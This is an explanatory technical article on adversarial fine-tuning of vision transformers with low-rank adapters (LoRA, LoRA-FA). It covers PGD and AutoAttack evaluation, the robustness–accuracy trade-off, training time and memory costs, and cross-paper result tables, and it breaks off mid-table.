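# Adversarial fine-tuning with low-rank adapters: robustness gained, clean accuracy lost, communication saved

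## What are adversarial fine-tuning and low-rank adapters?

Adversarial fine-tuning further trains a pre-trained neural network on inputs that an algorithm has altered to cause errors, so that the network still answers correctly when someone slightly tampers with its input. A low-rank adapter (LoRA, from "low-rank adaptation") is a small set of new weights added to the network. Fine-tuning updates only these weights and leaves the original ones frozen. Adversarial training grew out of work on the security of image classifiers, and LoRA began as a way to adapt large language models without retraining all their weights.

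An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within a limit called the perturbation budget (ε), so that a model gets it wrong. For images, most researchers measure a change by the largest shift in any single colour value (the ℓ∞ norm). A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move every colour value of every pixel by up to 8 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255, about 3% of the range. Researchers write this budget as 8/255, 8 or 0.031, depending on how they scale pixels.

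Clean accuracy, which some papers call benign accuracy, is the share of unperturbed test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after a specified attack at a specified budget. The two can differ greatly. In *FullLoRA*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained an image classifier in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The classifier had a clean accuracy of 98.65% and a robust accuracy of 0.00% at a budget of 8/255.

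### Training against an attack

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that make the average loss L as small as possible. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an adversary inside that average:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\right]$$

Here x is an input drawn from the data distribution 𝒟, y is its label and δ is the perturbation. The inner maximisation holds the weights fixed and searches for the perturbation that raises the loss most, as an attacker would. The outer minimisation then holds that perturbation fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss, which is ordinary training on perturbed inputs. Training alternates between these two steps on each batch. Each weight update makes the old perturbations out of date, so the algorithm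 has to compute new ones, and a ten-step attack adds ten forward and backward passes to every update. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) write in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* that adversarial training is typically more than ten times slower than ordinary training.

Neither loop has a guaranteed solution. The inner problem has many local maxima, and a search that follows gradients could stop at a poor one. Mądry and colleagues checked this by restarting their attack from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of test images. The maxima they found were well separated but had nearly the same loss, with no outliers. They conjecture from this that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better than they did. For the outer loop, they rely on Danskin's theorem, under which the gradient at the worst-case perturbation is a valid direction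 of descent for the whole problem. The theorem's conditions do not strictly hold for real networks, and the attack finds only an approximate worst case. The loss still fell steadily in training, so the evidence for the method is mostly experimental.

Adversarial fine-tuning solves the same problem but starts θ at pre-trained weights instead of random ones. Yuan and colleagues, for instance, start from weights pre-trained on the ImageNet-1K photographs, add a randomly initialised classification layer and train for 40 epochs. They compute the loss only on adversarial images, which they generate with a ten-step attack.

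### Attacks, and what a robust accuracy is worth

The simplest attack in common use is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It takes a single step of full size ε in the direction that raises the loss:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and after each one moves the result back inside the budget (the operator Π below):

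$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y)\big)\Big)$$

S is the set of allowed perturbations, and PGD-20 means 20 PGD steps. The CW attack, named after Carlini and Wagner, uses a different loss, which compares the score of the correct class with that of the highest-scoring wrong class. Mądry and colleagues optimise this loss with PGD steps.

AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks that Croce and Hein assembled to require no tuning (*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, 2020). It consists of FAB, Square Attack, and two versions of PGD that need no hand-set parameters. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein use several attacks because on some models one fails dramatically while another works well, and because attacks with similar success rates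 often succeed on different images. RobustBench, a public leaderboard with more than 120 defended models, scores its entries with AutoAttack, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

All of this matters because a robust accuracy is only an upper bound. A score of 50% means that one attack failed on half of the test images. It does not mean that no harmful perturbation exists for them, and a feeble attack will produce a flattering score. Mądry and colleagues tested a single adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network in several ways, always with a budget of 8:

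| Attack on the same network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 87.3% |
| PGD-7, computed on a normally trained copy of the network | 86.0% |
| FGSM | 56.1% |
| PGD-7 | 50.0% |
| CW, 30 steps | 46.8% |
| PGD-20 | 45.8% |

Knowing an attack's name may not be enough to judge its strength. In this table, CW is about as strong as PGD-20, but when Zhang and colleagues ran both on their own network, it scored 56.61% under PGD-20 and 81.24% under CW. Comparing networks on CW alone would have made theirs look far safer than it was.

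The budget matters just as much. Mądry and colleagues point to an earlier paper by Shaham, Yamada and Negahban, which reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. An attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image the same flat grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. The reported accuracy was that high only because the attack used, FGSM, was weak.

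Using a weak attack during training can also leave a network vulnerable to stronger attacks. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on FGSM examples with a large budget, the networks overfitted to that narrow set of perturbations and had no robustness against PGD.

### TRADES and MART

The min-max objective contains no separate term for clean inputs, so it offers no direct way to say how much clean accuracy one is willing to pay. Zhang and colleagues supply one. They split the robust error into two parts:

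$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}=\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}+\mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}$$

The natural error $\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}$ counts inputs that the model gets wrong without any attack. The boundary error $\mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}$ counts inputs that the model gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary, so that a permitted perturbation can tip them over. Their training loss, TRADES, has one term for each:

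$$\min_f\ \mathbb{E}\left\{\mathcal{L}\big(f(X),Y\big)+\frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|X'-X\|\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}\big(f(X),f(X')\big)\right\}$$

The first term is the usual loss on the clean input X with its label Y. The second does not use the label and penalises any difference between the outputs on X and on its perturbed version X′. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) uses KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, as that penalty. At X′ = X the penalty is at its minimum and its gradient is zero, so an attack started there would not move. The algorithm therefore starts the attack from a tiny random displacement.

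The factor 1/λ controls the trade-off between robust and clean accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 5 for a small network (ResNet-18) trained on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under PGD-20 at 0.031 rose from 26.53% to 50.64%, and clean accuracy fell from 91.31% to 81.72%. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, clean accuracy fell by only a quarter of a point over the same range (99.41% to 99.16%), probably because the task is easier. MART, a related loss, reweights the examples the model misclassifies, according to *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ding and Wang, 2026).

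### Why clean accuracy falls

The CIFAR-10 architecture that Mądry and colleagues used reaches 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. Both figures come from training every weight, without an adapter. The loss of about eight points is therefore due to the adversarial objective, and any clean accuracy lost by adding an adapter should be measured from 87.3%.

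In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when they trained on few samples, most clearly on MNIST. One might expect this benefit, since adversarial examples are extra, unusually instructive training data. But it shrank as they added data and eventually became a loss.

Their explanation uses a toy problem that can be solved on paper. Each input belongs to class y = +1 or y = −1 with equal probability. Its first feature is strong, equal to y with probability p (say 0.95) and to −y otherwise. The other d features are weak. Each follows a normal distribution with variance 1 and mean ηy, where η is small, on the order of 1/√d. A single weak feature is almost useless for predicting the class. But the average of all d weak features has mean ηy and variance 1/d, so its sign matches y more than 99%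 of the time when η is at least 3/√d. A classifier trained to maximize clean accuracy will therefore use the weak features.

Now let an attacker shift every feature by 2η. The strong feature hardly notices, since its values are ±1. The weak features move from mean ηy to mean −ηy, and their average now points to the wrong class more than 99% of the time. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ on this problem has a robust accuracy of at most

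$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With p = 0.95, the factor is 19, so a model with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%.

The factor comes from the relative sizes of two groups of inputs. In 5% of clean inputs, the strong feature is misleading. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy must get most of these right, which it can do only by following the weak features when they disagree with the strong one. In 95% of attacked inputs, the strong feature is correct but the weak features disagree with it, so following the weak features gives the wrong answer. Giving up one point of clean accuracy on the small group can therefore raise robust accuracy by up to 19 points on the large one. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy. More data would not help, because the conflict is a property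 of the distribution.

One objection is that the toy problem assumes its conclusion. It rules out a classifier that is both very accurate and robust, yet people seem to be both when they classify photographs. Tsipras and colleagues answer that people score below the best models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use brittle patterns that people ignore. They add that even where an accurate and robust classifier exists, today's networks may still depend on brittle patterns, and will lose accuracy when training removes them.

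Whether real photographs contain such patterns is an empirical matter, and Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, found a neat way to test it. They define a feature as any function f from an input to a number, scaled to mean zero and variance one. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label, so that E[y·f(x)] is positive. It is robustly useful if the correlation stays positive after the worst permitted perturbation of each input:

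$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma,\qquad \gamma>0$$

Here Δ(x) is the set of permitted perturbations. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust.

They took each CIFAR-10 training image, chose a class t for it, perturbed the image slightly until a normally trained network classified it as t, and relabelled it t. To a person, the resulting training set looks mislabelled, such as a picture of a dog with the label "cat". They then trained a new network on this set in the ordinary way and tested it on unmodified, correctly labelled images. The new network classified 63.3% of them correctly when t was chosen at random, and 43.7% when t was determined by the original class (for example, every dog was relabelled "cat"). Guessing would give 10%, and training on the original data gave 95.3%.

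The lower figure, from the fixed version, is the stronger evidence. In the random version, a little ordinary, visible information can leak into the labels, as Goh pointed out in a response to the paper. In the fixed version, everything a person can see in the image points to a wrong class, so a network that relied on it would do worse than chance on the real test set. The network must therefore have learned from the tiny perturbations, and what it learned carried over to real photographs.

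Normally trained networks use non-robust features because those features improve accuracy. The adversarial loss penalizes reliance on them, so the network stops using them and loses the clean accuracy they provided. Ilyas and colleagues note that adversarial examples can also have other causes, and Nakkiran constructed some that don't exploit non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues also describe a data distribution on which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but only robust training finds it. The conflict between robustness and clean accuracy is common in practice, but no theorem shows that it always occurs.

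Network size also matters, because a boundary that keeps a distance of ε from every data point is more complicated than one that merely separates the classes. When Mądry and colleagues trained their smallest networks against PGD, the networks predicted the same class for every input, although ordinary training of the same networks gave accurate classifiers. This gives some reason to be wary of any method that restricts what training can change, but a result for small networks does not necessarily apply to a large frozen network with a small adapter.

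### The vision transformer and its adapter

Most of the image experiments with adapters use a vision transformer (ViT), which cuts an image into square patches and turns each patch into a vector with a patch embedding layer. A 32 × 32 pixel image cut into 4 × 4 pixel patches gives 64 vectors, and the network adds one more, the classification token. In ViT-B, the "base" size, the vectors have 768 entries and pass through 12 blocks of identical design.

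Each block has two parts. The first is self-attention, which lets the patches exchange information. Three weight matrices, the attention projections, turn every vector into a query, a key and a value; the match between one patch's query and another patch's key sets how much of the second patch's value reaches the first. A fourth matrix, the output projection, mixes the result. The second part is a pair of feed-forward layers that treat each vector separately, expanding it from 768 entries to 3,072 and shrinking it back. Before each part comes a layer normalisation, which rescales the vector x using its own mean μ and standard deviation σ:

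$$\mathrm{LN}(x)=\alpha\cdot\frac{x-\mu(x)}{\sigma(x)}+\beta$$

The scale α and the shift β are trainable weights. After the last block, a classification head turns the vector at the classification token into one score per class.

LoRA leaves all of these parts in place. Next to a frozen weight matrix W with d rows and k columns it puts two thin matrices, B with d rows and r columns and A with r rows and k columns, and the layer then computes with

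$$W+BA$$

Training updates only A and B. (LoRA-FA, a variant, also freezes A and trains only B.) The inner dimension r, called the rank, sets the adapter's size and limits what it can express. The correction to the layer's output is BAx. Because A first reduces the input x to r numbers, the correction depends on x only through those numbers, however long training lasts. After training, one can add BA to W, which leaves the network no larger or slower than the original.

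In the placement that Yuan and colleagues describe as standard, adapters go on the query, key and value projections and on the two feed-forward layers. The output projection, the layer normalisations, the patch embedding and the head get none. An adapter holds r(d + k) weights where W holds dk. At rank 32, one block of ViT-B comes out as follows:

| Matrix | Frozen weights | Adapter weights |
|---|---|---|
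| Query, key, value (each 768 × 768) | 589,824 each | 49,152 each |
| Two feed-forward layers (each 768 × 3,072) | 2,359,296 each | 122,880 each |

Over the 12 blocks this makes

$$12\times\big[\,3\times(768+768)\times32+2\times(768+3072)\times32\,\big]=4{,}718{,}592$$

or 4.72 million trainable weights, which matches the count that Yuan and colleagues report. The whole model has about 85 million, so the adapter amounts to roughly 5.5% of it. The count is proportional to the rank: the same placement takes 1.18 million weights at rank 8 and 9.44 million at rank 64.

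## How is an adapter trained against attacks, and what does it save?

An adapter changes only the weight update, the last part of a training step. The attack that comes before it is unchanged and takes up most of the step, so training 5.5% of the weights still takes far more than 5.5% of the compute of full fine-tuning. The savings differ for memory, storage and time, and published measurements conflict on whether LoRA saves any time.

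### One training step

With PGD-10, the attack that Yuan and colleagues train against, one update on a batch of images goes like this:

1. Run the images through the current model, in which every adapted layer computes Wx + BAx, and compute the loss.
2. Back-propagate the loss through every layer down to the pixels and take one PGD step.
3. Repeat until the images have moved ten times.
4. Hold the perturbed images fixed and run them through the model once more. Back-propagate the loss to A and B, and let the optimiser adjust those two matrices. W does not change.

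*Lorica* (Qi, Xue and colleagues, 2025), which trains robust models jointly across many devices, follows the same order and updates the classification head along with the adapter.

The attack has to target the current model, adapter included. Mądry and colleagues found that perturbations computed on an ordinary network barely affect an adversarially trained one. Attacking the frozen pre-trained network once and reusing the images in every epoch would take far less compute, but the adapter would soon have little left to learn from them.

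Freezing W does not take it out of the calculation either. Write g for the gradient of the loss with respect to a layer's output. The gradient with respect to the layer's input x is then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x}=(W+BA)^{\top}g$$

and the attack needs this for every layer in turn until it reaches the pixels. Ordinary LoRA fine-tuning can stop back-propagating at the lowest adapter, but an attack cannot. A PGD-10 step therefore takes about eleven forward and eleven backward passes, ten for the attack and one for the update, whichever weights are trainable.

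The difference between the methods lies in the weight gradients. Full fine-tuning computes one as large as W itself, and LoRA computes two thin ones:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W}=g\,x^{\top},\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial B}=g\,(Ax)^{\top},\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial A}=B^{\top}g\,x^{\top}$$

By a rough count, LoRA saves at most about 4% of the computation in adversarial training with ten attack steps per update. The forward product Wx, the input gradient Wᵀg and the weight gradient gxᵀ each take about the same number of multiplications, counted here as one unit. A backward pass that computes both gradients should therefore take about twice as long as a forward pass, and the full fine-tuning timings in *LoRA Is Slower Than You Think* (2025) give a ratio of about 1.9. An attack step needs the first two products, a full update needs all three, and a LoRA update needs the first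 two plus the adapter's own small products. The total is 10 × 2 + 3 = 23 units for full fine-tuning and slightly more than 22 for LoRA.

Some programs do more work than this because a standard call that back-propagates a loss also computes the gradient of every trainable weight. A carelessly written attack therefore computes ten sets of weight gradients that it never uses. Full fine-tuning then takes 11 × 3 = 33 units, while LoRA still takes about 22 because its large matrices are frozen. On such a program, LoRA could save up to a third of the computation.

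### Training time

The measurements fall on both sides of zero:

| Comparison | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues, ViT-B, CIFAR-10, 40 epochs, RTX 3090 | 11.17 h | 8.10 h | −27% |
| Yuan and colleagues, ImageNet, four RTX 3090s | 207 h | 151 h | −27% |
| Qi and colleagues, ViT-B, CIFAR-10, TRADES, one epoch | 1,900 s | 1,600 s | −16% |
| Qi and colleagues, ViT-L, CIFAR-10, TRADES, one epoch | 6,380 s | 4,900 s | −23% |
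| Wang and colleagues, ViT-B, CIFAR-10, one step, RTX 4090 | 1.118 s | 1.629 s | +46% |

(ViT-L is the "large" vision transformer, with about 292 million weights.)

A saving of 27% is far above the 4% ceiling, which suggests that the attack computes weight gradients it doesn't use. The best evidence is a run in which Yuan and colleagues trained only the patch embedding layer (0.04 million weights), with no adapter. It took 7.42 hours, or 66% of the time for full fine-tuning, close to the 67% (22 of 33 units) expected if the attack in full fine-tuning computes those gradients. They don't say whether it does, and nobody has tested this inference from the timings. If it is right, the comparison overstates how much time LoRA saves. Without the unused gradients, full fine-tuning would take about 23/33 of 11.17 hours, or 7.8 hours, which is slightly less than LoRA took.

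In the same experiments, training time depended little on the number of trainable weights. Yuan and colleagues' variant, FullLoRA, also puts adapters on the patch embedding and the head, and adds layer normalisation before each adapter. Raising its rank from 8 to 64 increased the trainable weights more than sevenfold, from 1.27 to 9.62 million, but lengthened training by only 11%, from 7.87 to 8.72 hours. Aurora, another method for fine-tuning with few weights, trains only 0.09 million but took 11.48 hours, longer than full fine-tuning. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the many extra matrix products required by its decomposition of the weights.

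Reducing the computation in each pass saves more training time than shrinking the update. AGAT, which drops some image patches during adversarial training, cut full fine-tuning to 5.76 hours in the same set-up, compared with 8.10 hours for LoRA alone. Combining AGAT with LoRA reduced the time to 3.81 hours, but AGAT lowered robust accuracy by several points in both cases.

It is harder to explain why LoRA was so much slower for Wang and colleagues. Hardware can change the result, but the card alone does not account for the disagreement. Qi and colleagues timed one epoch on five devices with full fine-tuning and with Sylva, an earlier version of their method that uses ordinary LoRA. For ViT-L, Sylva was 29% faster than full fine-tuning on a Jetson AGX Orin (a computer for vehicles) and only 6% faster on an RTX 3090. But on an RTX 4090, the card that Wang and colleagues used, Sylva was still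 17% faster for ViT-B.

The remaining possible explanations are the workload and the software. Qi and colleagues train with TRADES and use patches of 16 × 16 pixels, while Wang and colleagues use patches of 4 × 4. Wang and colleagues do not state their batch size or how many attack steps they train with. Their times imply 391 training steps per epoch, which for 50,000 images means batches of 128. A different number of attack steps would lengthen or shorten both methods in roughly the same proportion, so it cannot explain why one overtakes the other.

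Yuan and colleagues trained ViT-B on CIFAR-10 for 40 epochs on an RTX 3090, and Wang and colleagues trained it on a newer RTX 4090, also for 40 epochs. Full fine-tuning took 11.17 hours on the older card and 4.86 on the newer one, while LoRA took 8.10 and 7.08. This suggests that some part of LoRA training did not speed up with the newer card.

The most likely explanation is the overhead of the adapters themselves. During training, BA is separate from W, so each adapted layer computes three matrix products instead of one and then adds the results. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) confirms that an unmerged adapter adds computation in both training and inference, most noticeably on a single GPU. At rank 32, the adapters add only about 6% to the arithmetic in ViT-B's adapted layers. But a GPU runs each product as a separate job (a kernel), and thin matrices use its hardware inefficiently.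 *LoRA Is Slower Than You Think* gives this as the reason LoRA sometimes took longer than full fine-tuning on an A100 with batches of four texts. Those tests used ordinary fine-tuning, whereas under PGD-10 the model incurs this overhead eleven times per update.

Training speed also depends on implementation. Cherniuk, Mikhalev and Oseledets (2023), in *Run LoRA Run*, sped up the training of language models by as much as 28% by choosing the best order for LoRA's matrix products. A program that forms the full matrix W + BA in every forward pass, for example, has to compute a full-sized gradient before reducing it to A and B, and so loses the saving that LoRA should bring. This does not show that kernels or product order caused the 46%. Showing that would require running both programs on the same machine.

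One remedy would be to add BA to W once per update, attack the merged network, and separate the two again for the weight update. This is possible because the weights stay fixed while the attack runs. For ViT-B with batches of 128 small images, forming the merged matrices would take well under 1% of the computation of one forward pass. The attack on the merged network would run as fast as on a network without adapters. Yuan, Wang and Qi and their colleagues do not describe doing this.

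### Memory

During training, a GPU's memory holds the weights, their gradients, the optimiser's running averages of past gradients, and the activations, which are the intermediate results that the backward pass needs. LoRA shrinks the gradients and running averages to the size of the adapter, but all the weights and most of the activations stay in memory. The attack adds little to peak memory use, because each attack step can discard its activations before the next begins.

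Wang and colleagues give formulas for the part of training memory that depends on the number of weights, N. At 32-bit precision, the weights take 4N bytes, the gradients another 4N, and the optimiser 4N for SGD with momentum or 8N for Adam. For their ViT-B, which has 85.2 million weights and was trained with SGD, the gradients and optimiser state take 0.63 GiB. LoRA can therefore remove at most 0.63 GiB from the 6.55 GiB peak of full fine-tuning. It lowered the measured peak by 0.42 GiB, or 6%, to 6.13 GiB. The adapter's own weights and activations probably account for most of the difference between this saving and the 0.63 GiB limit. Their sparse method, SAFT, which updates selected entries of W and adds no adapter, had a lower peak of 5.58 GiB and took as long per step as full fine-tuning.

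Qi and colleagues measured much larger savings:

| GPU memory (GB) | ResNet-18 | ViT-T | ViT-B | ViT-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 1.25 | 1.04 | 4.86 | 11.43 |
| LoRA | 0.98 | 0.89 | 3.14 | 6.63 |
| LoRA-FA | 0.49 | 0.45 | 1.57 | 3.32 |

LoRA saves 42% on ViT-L here, against 6% on Wang and colleagues' ViT-B, partly because the balance between weights and activations differs. Activation memory grows in proportion to the batch size and the number of patches, while the memory for weights, gradients and optimiser state depends on neither. Wang and colleagues point out that their test, with a large batch and a fairly small network, is the least favourable case for saving on the weights. For ViT-H, with 632 million weights, they calculate 9.42 GiB for weights, gradients and Adam's state together, of which the frozen weights are only a quarter. Fine-tuning every weight of the language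 model Llama3-70B with AdamW, a variant of Adam, takes more than 1 TB before counting any activations, according to *LoRA-FA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023).

Using LoRA on ViT-L saved Qi and colleagues 4.8 GB of memory, more than the 3.5 GB or so that gradients and two Adam states for 292 million weights occupy at 32 bits. The rest must have come from storing fewer activations. This can happen when only some layers have adapters, because a frozen layer without an adapter does not need its input to compute a weight gradient.

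### Why LoRA-FA saves more

Training A requires keeping x, the layer's full input, in memory until the backward pass, because the gradient of A depends on x. The gradient of B needs only Ax from the forward pass, which has r entries. LoRA-FA freezes A at its random starting value and trains only B, so an adapted layer stores Ax for its update instead of x. For a ViT-B attention projection at rank 32, that is 32 numbers per patch instead of 768. Freezing B and training A would also halve the trainable weights, but the layer would still have to store x.

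Most other LoRA variants don't reduce this memory use. *CARE-LoRA* (2026) lists several that train even fewer weights, start from better initial values or compress the frozen weights to 4 bits, but all of them still store the full input.

Zhang and colleagues work out the memory for a square layer of width d at 16-bit precision. The table applies their formulas to a 768 × 768 projection with rank r = 32, a batch of b = 128 images and s = 65 vectors per image:

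| Stored during training | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | LoRA-FA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 2d² = 1.18 MB | 2(d² + 2dr) = 1.28 MB | 2(d² + 2dr) = 1.28 MB |
| Gradients | 2d² = 1.18 MB | 4dr = 0.10 MB | 2dr = 0.05 MB |
| Optimiser state | 4d² = 2.36 MB | 8dr = 0.20 MB | 4dr = 0.10 MB |
| Activations | 2bsd = 12.78 MB | 2bsd + 2bsr = 13.31 MB | 2bsr = 0.53 MB |

LoRA reduces this layer's memory from 17.5 MB to 14.9 MB, and LoRA-FA reduces it to 2.0 MB. The proportional saving across a whole network is much smaller, because the attention scores, the layer normalisations and the non-linear functions between the feed-forward layers need their own stored values for back-propagation, whichever weights are frozen. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Llama2-7B without attacks, LoRA-FA needed 52.2 GB. LoRA and every other variant they tried ran out of memory on an 80 GB card, so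 LoRA-FA saved at least a third.

The memory figures for LoRA-FA under attack are less reliable. In Qi and colleagues' table, LoRA-FA uses exactly half of LoRA's memory for all four networks. It does train exactly half as many adapter weights, but those are a tiny part of the total, and the frozen weights take the same space in both, so measured totals would be very unlikely to halve all four times. Elsewhere in the same paper, Lorica, which trains with LoRA-FA, uses 5.37 GB on ViT-L, where full fine-tuning and LoRA again use 11.43 and 6.63 GB. Lorica's added loss terms probably don't explain why it uses more than half of LoRA's memory, because the only one that needs extra stored weights needs just a reference copy of the adapter, which takes a few megabytes. The halved figures may have been calculated rather than measured, so 5.37 GB, 19% less than LoRA, is the safer number.

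LoRA-FA also saves some time because the backward pass no longer computes a gradient for A. In Qi and colleagues' tests on ViT-L, an epoch took 4,390 seconds with LoRA-FA and 4,900 with LoRA. The freed memory can save more time indirectly by leaving room for larger batches. On Llama2-7B, Zhang and colleagues could increase the batch size from 8 to 12.

Freezing A makes the adapter less flexible, because training can no longer choose which r combinations of the input the correction depends on. No choice of B can recover a direction of the input that A discards. Zhang and colleagues argue that nothing is lost because a different B can make up for a frozen A, but their theorem states this only as an approximation, and it cannot hold exactly in general. They also rescale the gradient of B to bring the update as close as possible to that of full fine-tuning. The scaling factor depends only on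 A, so a program can compute it once at the start, and it occupies about 8 KB at rank 64. On ordinary language tasks, LoRA-FA with this rescaling scored about as well as LoRA or better.

### Merging and storage

One can merge a LoRA or LoRA-FA adapter into W after training because

$$Wx+BAx=(W+BA)\,x$$

for every x. (Many programs multiply BA by a constant, which goes into the sum as well.) The merged network computes the same function up to rounding, so its clean and robust accuracy should not change. Older adapter methods insert additional layers between the existing ones, which the input has to pass through one after another. According to *LoRA* (2021), the paper that introduced the method, such layers inevitably add delay, although large batches can hide some of it.

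An adapter can be merged into W only if it is a linear function of the same x that W receives. Yuan and colleagues' FullLoRA computes Wx + BA·LN(x), where LN is the layer normalisation. Doubling x doubles Wx but leaves LN(x) practically unchanged, so no fixed matrix can replace the sum. FullLoRA therefore has to keep its adapters separate for as long as the model is in use. Yuan and colleagues call the overhead negligible, citing training times of 8.38 hours with the normalisations and 8.23 hours with the same adapters without them. This comparison measures the time added by the normalisations, but not the overhead of leaving the adapters unmerged.

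An operator may also keep adapters separate to save storage. At 32-bit precision, a fully fine-tuned ViT-B occupies about 340 MB and a rank-32 adapter about 19 MB. Ten robust models for ten tasks would take 3.4 GB as full copies, but about 0.53 GB as one shared network with ten adapters. *S-LoRA* (2023) describes a system that serves thousands of adapters over one base model. Each merged network is a full-sized copy, so an operator who wants to run several tasks at once has to choose between smaller storage and faster layers. An operator deploying a single robust model has every reason to merge.

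## How do adapters compare with full fine-tuning?

On image classifiers, a low-rank adapter usually gives robust accuracy a few points lower than full fine-tuning does. Results for clean accuracy vary between papers. For ViT-B trained on adversarial images alone, LoRA matches or slightly beats full fine-tuning in two papers and falls three to six points short in a third. Yuan and colleagues and Wang and colleagues, whose papers supplied most of the timings above, report conflicting results. A third set of results comes from *Hyper Adversarial Tuning for Boosting Adversarial Robustness of Pretrained Large Vision Models* (Lv, Cao and colleagues, 2024), which uses LoRA as a baseline for a method that generates several adapters with a second network.

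### The results side by side

In all nine comparisons below, ViT-B is trained for 40 epochs on adversarial images only and tested with AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255. Each pair of figures gives full fine-tuning first and LoRA second. The robustness gap is the robust accuracy of full fine-tuning minus that of LoRA.

| Data | Source | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, full → LoRA | AutoAttack, full → LoRA | Gap |
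|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Yuan and colleagues | 98.65 | 82.83 → 84.11 | 48.26 → 45.13 | 3.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wang and colleagues | 96.26 | 85.04 → 79.51 | 41.16 → 38.63 | 2.53 |
| CIFAR-10 | Lv and colleagues | 97.52 | 87.22 → 87.87 | 48.55 → 47.25 | 1.30 |
| CIFAR-100 | Yuan and colleagues | 78.39 | 61.02 → 63.91 | 27.49 → 22.53 | 4.96 |
| CIFAR-100 | Wang and colleagues | 86.10 | 64.14 → 60.78 | 22.58 → 19.76 | 2.82 |
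| TinyImageNet | Yuan and colleagues | 84.89 | 44.79 → 45.12 | 22.07 → 18.42 | 3.65 |
| TinyImageNet | Wang and colleagues | 80.94 | 58.82 → 55.53 | 14.92 → 4.89 | 10.03 |
| Imagenette | Yuan and colleagues | 98.00 | 93.40 → 94.00 | 67.60 → 60.00 | 7.60 |
| ImageNet | Yuan and colleagues | 85.79 | 73.82 → 73.84 | 47.39 → 42.32 | 5.07 |

CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. TinyImageNet has 200 ImageNet classes, with the images shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels, and Imagenette has ten ImageNet classes that are easy to tell apart. Yuan and colleagues used only 500 Imagenette images for testing, so sampling error alone could move either robust accuracy on that dataset by about two points. On the CIFAR test sets, which have 10,000 images each, sampling error could move a robust accuracy by about half a point.

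The gap is positive in all nine rows and for the two other transformers that both papers tested on CIFAR-10. Swin-B is a transformer that computes attention within small windows of the image.

| Network | Source | Weights | Clean, full → LoRA | AutoAttack, full → LoRA | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Yuan and colleagues | 47.3 M | 79.94 → 78.31 | 46.22 → 41.37 | 4.85 |
| ViT-S | Wang and colleagues | 21.4 M | 83.09 → 75.57 | 40.53 → 34.97 | 5.56 |
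| Swin-B | Yuan and colleagues | 86.7 M | 81.29 → 80.94 | 46.57 → 43.08 | 3.49 |
| Swin-B | Wang and colleagues | 85.9 M | 72.00 → 67.29 | 35.92 → 29.85 | 6.07 |

In both papers, LoRA does worse on these two networks than on ViT-B, and it loses some clean accuracy on them even in Yuan and colleagues' results. One of the networks called ViT-S is twice the size of the other, so their rows don't replicate each other.

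Qi and colleagues got the opposite result on transformers. They trained with TRADES on CIFAR-10, for 50 epochs on the two smaller networks and 100 on the two larger ones:

| | ResNet-18 | ViT-T | ViT-B | ViT-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, full fine-tuning | 62.05 | 60.14 | 64.37 | 70.66 |
| Clean, LoRA | 59.35 | 63.27 | 69.73 | 75.91 |
| Clean, LoRA-FA | 60.04 | 63.38 | 69.43 | 75.94 |
| Robust, full fine-tuning | 54.36 | 53.28 | 59.02 | 62.18 |
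| Robust, LoRA | 48.22 | 58.72 | 61.14 | 64.69 |
| Robust, LoRA-FA | 46.73 | 57.28 | 62.10 | 62.98 |

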